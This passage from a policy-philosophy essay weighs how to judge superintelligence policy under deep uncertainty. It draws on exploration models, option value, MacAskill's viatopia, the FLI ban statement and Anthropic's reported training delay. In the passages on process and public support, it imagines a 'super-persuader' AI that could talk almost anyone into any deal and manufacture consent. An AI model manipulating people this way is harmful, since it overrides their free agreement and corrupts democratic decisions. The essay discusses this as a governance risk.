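| Random | Picks any project at random | near 0 |

The gap between the precise and free-picking agents is just chance. The free-picking agent started with eleven options it couldn't rule out and ended with one, so its imprecise credences did it almost no harm. The harm came from the defaulting agent's rule of choosing the safe option whenever the comparison was unclear. It never tried a project, so it never learnt which ones were good.

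This is a clear illustration, but the defaulting agent's score follows directly from its rule. The agent may not try anything it is unsure about, and it starts out unsure about everything, so all 300 runs were bound to give the same result. The agents also get feedback on exactly what they care about soon after each choice. When the essay removes this feedback and allows only one decision, acting on a best guess does no better than tossing a coin. The essay accepts that DiGiovanni is right about such cases.

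A third model asks whether exploring is worthwhile when it may do harm. Staying in a familiar area is worth 1 per step. An unfamiliar area is worth 2 per step with probability p, and otherwise costs the explorer 50 once, after which she goes home. If there are T steps in all, exploring is better when

2Tp + (T − 51)(1 − p) > T, or p > 51/(T + 51)

The last column of this table shows what happens if the harm subtracts 50 and also leaves the explorer with nothing afterwards. That column isn't from the essay.

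| Steps available | Chance of success needed if the explorer can go home | Chance needed if she can't |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 84% | 86% |
| 50 | 51% | 67% |
| 100 | 34% | 60% |
| 250 | 17% | 55% |
| 500 | 9% | 52% |

Someone who can say only that p lies between 15 and 90 per cent can decide without a best guess if she has 500 steps and can go home. She should explore, because exploring is better at every probability in her range. But if failure is final, the chance needed to justify exploring never falls below 50 per cent, however much time she has, so her range doesn't settle whether she should explore. This matters for superintelligence because Soares argues that nobody would survive the first failure to learn from it.

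DiGiovanni replied in the comments that he never recommended inaction as a default, since his conclusion also applies to doing nothing. He also argued that finding some new considerations is much easier than finding all those that could reverse a verdict, and that nobody knows how much time is left to use what they learn. The engineer answered that any information should at least rule out some options, and that the real disagreement is about how far success with short-run predictions carries over to the long run. He asked what observation would change DiGiovanni's mind, which is a good question for anyone who suspends judgement. The evidence so far favours DiGiovanni on how far short-run success carries over, since accuracy on the Forecasting Research Institute's short-run questions had almost no correlation with beliefs about long-run risks.

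The models also don't show which AI policy counts as exploring. In the simulations, nothing happens unless the agent acts. AI companies, however, will go on building and testing systems whether or not a particular citizen has a view, and she can learn from what they find. People would learn about powerful AI by building more powerful systems. But a long, industry-wide slowdown would let them learn whether rivals keep agreements to slow down and whether safety research makes good use of the time, which nobody can learn while everyone is racing.

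## Judging the next step without judging the destination

A voter who has suspended judgement about the society of 2100 can still compare two AI bills that come before parliament next month. She can ask which direction each bill would move society, whether anyone could undo it later, and whether the people it affects have agreed to it. She doesn't seem to need a view of the final society to answer, and people with very different views of it might give the same answers.

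### Which way to move

Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2018), in *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, use what they call a vector field approach. A vector field assigns an arrow to every point in a space, as a weather map shows the wind's direction at each place. Here the points are political positions. They ask which way the prospect of superintelligence should move a person from the position she already holds, without asking which position is right.

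Their conclusions take a standard form. If someone thinks governments should now give an aim X amount of emphasis, the special circumstances of superintelligence should lead her to give it f(X) instead. Suppose a libertarian rates help for the poor at 2 out of 10 and a social democrat rates it at 7. If f adds 2, they move to 4 and 9. They still disagree, but they can both support a bill that does a little more for the poor than the present law. If f doubles the emphasis instead, a person who starts at 0 stays there.

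The method works only if superintelligence affects many positions in a similar way. If it affected every ideology differently, f would be only a "lookup table". Bostrom and colleagues also exclude patterns that nobody would want everyone to follow. If superintelligence gave each of two countries a stronger reason to attack the other, "attack each other more" would be a shared direction, but neither country would welcome it as a general rule.

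They sort the qualities a good policy should have into four groups. One of these, efficiency, concerns the total benefit available. Because superintelligence could bring unusually large gains and dangers, they want developers to take more care over safety than with ordinary technologies, and to progress fast enough for people now alive to benefit. Almost everyone can accept both aims, but the two conflict when a government has to decide whether to impose a year's delay. Bostrom's own delay calculation shows how far the answer depends on whose lives count.

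Allocation is about who gets what. A little girl in an Azerbaijani village who has never heard of AI would share the risk from superintelligence, so fairness requires that she also share in the benefits if it goes well. This argument doesn't depend on what the benefits turn out to be.

Bostrom and colleagues add that generosity could become very cheap. If the world economy grew to between 50 and 75 times its 2017 size, 5 per cent of it would give everyone $40,000 a year. Even a ruler who cared only slightly about the poor would then help them, so how generous the powerful are would matter less than whether any of them is completely indifferent. The paper calls this minimal generosity epsilon-magnanimity, after the letter mathematicians use for a tiny quantity. The economy would have to double about six times, which would take about 120 years at 3.5 per cent a year, the rate the surveyed economists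 expected for the United States if AI progresses rapidly. The argument is therefore most persuasive to people who expect much faster growth than those economists do. The argument also applies only to aims that people oppose because of their cost. Restoring privacy in the contented country, for example, might cost almost nothing, but its people would still object.

The population group concerns new beings, especially digital minds. If such minds could vote and copy themselves, a society would have to refuse some persons an equal vote, restrict the creation of new voters, or let the rich buy elections by paying for copies. The paper mentions splitting a vote between the original and its copies as one remedy. If someone made 99 copies, each of the hundred would have a hundredth of a vote. A society needs to agree on a remedy early, because digital populations could grow far faster than human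 ones.

Process covers how people make decisions. Bostrom and colleagues imagine a "super-persuader", an AI that could talk almost anyone into almost any deal. Consent would then be poor evidence that a deal was acceptable, and the law might have to recognise consent only from people with capable AI advisers of their own. They conclude that societies should be able to adapt their rules and principles as circumstances change.

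Arrows like these are most useful when a policy can follow one without setting back the others much. One example is sharing the benefits with everyone exposed to the risk. They are much less useful for setting priorities, because emphasis is relative. A minister who divides her whole week between ten aims can't give more time to all ten. An arrow also shows only the best direction from the present position. A walker in fog who always goes uphill will reach the top of a hill, but it may not be the highest one. The paper also assumes that superintelligence is coming and asks how to govern it, so its arrows give little help to someone deciding whether to allow it at all.

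### Waiting to find out

An irreversible choice is worth delaying if the delay will show whether it is good. Suppose a town can permanently hand its council's powers to an AI system. The system is equally likely to govern well, which is worth 100 compared with keeping the council, or badly, which is worth −80. The town can decide now or wait five years and watch what happens in towns that have already adopted the system. Waiting has a value of −5, and in this version of the example the town always learns whether the system would govern it well.

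| | System is good | System is bad | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adopt now | 100 | −80 | +10 |
| Never adopt | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Wait, then choose | 95 | −5 | +45 |

Adopting now is better than never adopting, but waiting is better than both. Option value is economists' term for the benefit of being able to choose later with better information. Waiting has option value here only because the transfer of power is permanent. If the town could dismiss a bad system after losing 6, adopting now would be worth 0.5 × 100 − 0.5 × 6 = +47, and the town would have no reason to wait.

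The town doesn't need to know how wonderful a good system would be. If r is the probability that waiting reveals the truth, waiting is better than adopting now by

r × 0.5 × 80 − 5 = 40r − 5

The value of a good system drops out of the calculation, so the town should wait if r is above one in eight, whether a good system is worth 100 or 1,000. Option value appeals to someone who can't judge the destination mainly because she needs only a rough idea of how bad the bad outcome would be.

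The loss from waiting is often the benefits people miss in the meantime. If waiting forfeits a twentieth of a good system's benefits, instead of a fixed 5, and still always reveals the truth, the town should wait when a good system is worth 1,000 but adopt it at once when it is worth 2,000. So someone judging whether a delay loses too much may still have to find a value for q.

Waiting can also close options. Suppose the regional government may impose a different system, worth −60, if the town waits. With r at 1, waiting is then better than adopting only if the chance of this is below about 32 per cent. Amodei argues similarly that one reason against stopping is that "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". People who die during a delay also lose all their options, so neither launching nor waiting is fully reversible.

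William MacAskill, who proposed the long reflection, and Guive Assadi think the coming century will very probably lock in values, institutions and the distribution of power. In *Against Maxipok* (2026), they argue that early decisions, such as which values developers give to AI or how people design the first global institutions, could then have permanent effects even if humanity never comes close to extinction. If they are right, others may make a society's choices for it while it waits. Keeping options open would take deliberate effort, such as laws against building AI systems that nobody can later correct.

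Sometimes waiting teaches little. The town can learn about budgets and crime from neighbours that decide first, but not if every town has to decide on the same day. Paul would add that some of what matters about living under the system may be clear only to people who do. And developers can't learn from a failure that, as Soares argues, nobody would survive. In each case r is low, though it isn't necessarily zero. Researchers can still study weaker systems, and even a low r can justify waiting when the possible loss is enormous.

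### A waystation instead of a utopia

MacAskill has tried to turn the idea of keeping options open into a goal. *Better Futures* (MacAskill, 2025) is a collection of essays about improving the futures in which humanity survives, as a complement to preventing its extinction. In Forethought's *Viatopia* (2026), he proposes aiming for an intermediate society that is on course for a nearly ideal future, whatever that future turns out to be. Similarly, a teenager who doesn't know what she wants to do with her life can still see that a good education will help, and travellers lost in the wilderness can climb to higher ground before they choose a direction.

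MacAskill contrasts this with two other approaches. Utopians design a perfect society and aim for it, but past designs look dreadful to later generations, and he expects ours to look no better. Protopians, a term from the futurist Kevin Kelly, solve the most urgent problems one at a time, an approach Popper recommended and called piecemeal engineering. MacAskill thinks this won't be enough when many huge problems arrive at once, because people will need a way to decide which to tackle first.

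MacAskill's provisional description of a good waystation builds on the philosopher John Rawls's list of goods that rational people want whatever else they want, such as health and freedom of thought. A society's equivalents might include wealth, scientific knowledge, the ability to avoid war and a very low risk of catastrophe. MacAskill adds conditions that would help a society choose its direction, including a wide range of possible futures and debates in which better arguments tend to win.

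One reader asked when this approach would recommend anything different from protopianism. MacAskill's example is the choice between speeding AI up to cure diseases and slowing it down to gain wisdom and security, which he says protopianism can't settle. But his list doesn't settle it either, because wealth and technology favour speed while low risk and good deliberation favour delay. He would need to say how much wealth and technology is worth giving up for lower risk and better deliberation, and that depends partly on where society is going.

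The list also includes keeping many futures possible and making the waystation stable enough that nobody can easily overturn it, and these aims can conflict. A constitution that no majority can amend protects free debate from a would-be dictator but also prevents citizens from correcting its mistakes. MacAskill can reply that every free society faces this problem, and that stability should protect only the process of choosing. That is reasonable, though people will disagree about which rules belong to the process. In the contented country, for example, some would say that privacy is part of free debate and others that it is just one preference among many.

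The philosopher Stephen Cave starts from nearly the opposite position. In *Principles for a New Utopianism* (2026), he argues that if artificial general intelligence is going to transform society, people must decide which transformations they want, and that avoiding an apocalypse isn't enough. He also draws on the disasters of the twentieth century, but concludes that people should hold utopian visions with humility rather than give them up. The two approaches are easier to combine than they sound, because judging the next step still requires some idea of what to look for, and people with a utopian vision can still prefer steps they can reverse.

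### Asking for agreement first

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of AI, published its *Statement on Superintelligence*. It calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, lasting at least until there is broad scientific consensus that developers will do it "safely and controllably", and strong public support. The statement has since gathered more than 70,000 signatures. Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) names the Duke and Duchess of Sussex, Hinton and Steve Bannon, the former adviser to Donald Trump, among the signatories. They presumably disagree about what a good society looks like, which suggests that people can agree on a procedure for developing AI without agreeing on the future it should lead to.

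The statement does make some assumptions about outcomes, including that the world can safely wait for superintelligence. Its preamble says that AI tools may bring unprecedented health and prosperity, so a signatory can expect many of the benefits without superintelligence. Someone who believes that only superintelligence could cure ageing in time to save her parents would consider the prohibition much more harmful. The statement also assumes that enforcing a ban would do less harm than the race it stops. Some critics fear that enforcement would require a global authority with almost unlimited power. Supporters answer that people can reasonably call for a rule before working out the details, as campaigners against child labour did.

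Neither condition requires the resulting society to be good. The contented country could meet both, since its systems are safe, do what their makers intended, and have nearly everyone's support. This isn't a mistake in the statement, which makes the conditions necessary for ending the ban, not sufficient. But even after both are met, a person deciding whether to welcome superintelligence will have to ask further questions.

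"Public support" also doesn't specify which public. When it launched the statement, the Future of Life Institute complained that companies were going ahead without "broad public consent". A referendum in the United States would consult about 4 per cent of the world's people and leave out the girl in Azerbaijan. A super-persuader could produce strong support anywhere. The condition would therefore have to specify how people came to agree, for instance after hearing both sides and without being influenced by AI systems designed to win them over.

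### Anthropic's delay

On 30 November 2026, Anthropic announced that it had moved the start of training for its next model from November to January, a delay that required nobody's agreement outside the company. It wanted to protect the model better against theft and improve its alignment. Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, reports that the company is also moving more than 100 technical staff from making models more capable to projects that include alignment. According to Ortutay, the company will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied with its progress on safety by January.

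This resembles the town that waits, learns and then chooses. The delay is short, the company can see whether its security has improved, and it has said what it will do if it hasn't. To judge this step, neither Anthropic nor its critics need to know what people will value in 2150.

*Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) reports modelling by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, which suggests that the delay will postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days, because Anthropic's research continues in the meantime. Lifland thinks this is a slight underestimate. Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using each new leading model to help develop more capable ones. If it did so throughout the period of rapid progress, AI would become able to fully automate AI research about two weeks later than otherwise, according to the model.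 Häggström now says that in his fog analogy he should have described Amodei's proposal as slowing from 90 km/h to 85, not to 50.

The delay could still be worthwhile despite these figures, because its main purpose is to make one model safer, and six weeks of work on security might do that even if dangerous capabilities arrive almost as soon. But people can't evaluate it as a way of giving the world more time without asking how much time the world needs. Lifland thinks that reducing the risk to a very low level would take many years, which would require an agreement with China. Amodei thinks that with the right choices developers can make the risks very small, and says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Amodei asserts this optimism more than he argues for it.

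Amodei's policy also assumes that it matters who gets there first. A commenter on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) illustrates the reasoning with an 80 per cent chance of a good result if Anthropic builds the decisive system and 60 per cent if a competitor does. Suppose that each is equally likely to be first, so the overall chance of a good result is 70 per cent. A delay raises Anthropic's 80 per cent to 83 but lowers its chance of being first. If that chance falls from 50 to 45 per cent, the overall chance becomes

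0.45 × 0.83 + 0.55 × 0.60 ≈ 0.704

and the delay is just worthwhile. If it falls to 40 per cent, the overall chance is about 0.692 and the delay does harm. The calculation contains no description of a future society, but it does contain the words "good result". Someone who thinks a world shaped by one American company would be bad even if the AI behaved perfectly would put different numbers in both places.

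The statement would therefore stop development until others are convinced that it is safe, whereas Anthropic continues unless it becomes convinced that it isn't. The company is also judging its own work, though Amodei wants legislation that would let governments block dangerous training and would require companies to admit independent evaluators. Another commenter asked whether outsiders could tell a real delay from a normal gap between projects. If they can't, the announcement provides little evidence to anyone outside Anthropic, including the rivals Amodei hopes will follow its example.

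### Options and consent need a standard too

Someone who wants to keep options open has to decide which options are worth keeping. A law against torturing digital minds removes an option that few people would want to keep. She also can't just count the futures that remain possible, because ten futures that differ only in the colour of the flag offer less choice than three with different forms of government. She needs a view about which differences matter, but she doesn't have to rank the futures themselves.

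Changing values make this harder. Suppose the contented country's constitution still allows citizens to bring back elections by a simple majority. If someone has designed the citizens never to want elections, that option is closed in practice. A government can therefore remove an option without forbidding anything, and asking the citizens to reflect may not reveal that the option is gone.

Leaving choices to later people also assumes that they are likely to choose at least as well as we would. A woman who is 90 per cent sure that her values are right, and gives later generations only a 60 per cent chance of having the right ones, has a reason to lock in her values now if she can. MacAskill and Williams would both tell her not to. MacAskill predicts that people will improve their values by reflecting on them, while Williams thinks her confidence rests on a mistake about what values are. She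 can't accept the advice to keep options open without taking some position on whose values to trust.

"Legitimate" needs its own standard, because a vote can't settle a question until people know who may vote and what counts as free agreement. This is manageable for a referendum next year, because existing democracies have electoral rolls and rules against bribery that their citizens mostly accept. It becomes much harder once minds can copy themselves or AI systems can persuade anyone of anything. Judgements about procedure are therefore least secure in the circumstances where people would most like to rely on them.

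DiGiovanni could also raise cluelessness here, since giving humanity more options gives them to cruel people as well as kind ones, and nobody knows how this balances out over the whole future. I think he would be right about keeping options open for a thousand years. His argument has much less force against protecting a model from theft, where the likely thieves and the likely damage are familiar. Some effects of Anthropic's delay are similarly familiar, but it may also affect rivals, legislators and the Chinese government in ways that are hard to foresee.

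Judging the next step still requires fewer assumptions about what is good than judging a whole society does. People who disagree about whether the contented country is a good place can agree that nobody should bring it about by fraud, and that its citizens should be able to leave. These are value judgements, and someone who thought a good enough cause justified fraud would reject the first. But most people hold much firmer views about fraud than about life in 2150, and they have seen enough fraud to know what they are judging.
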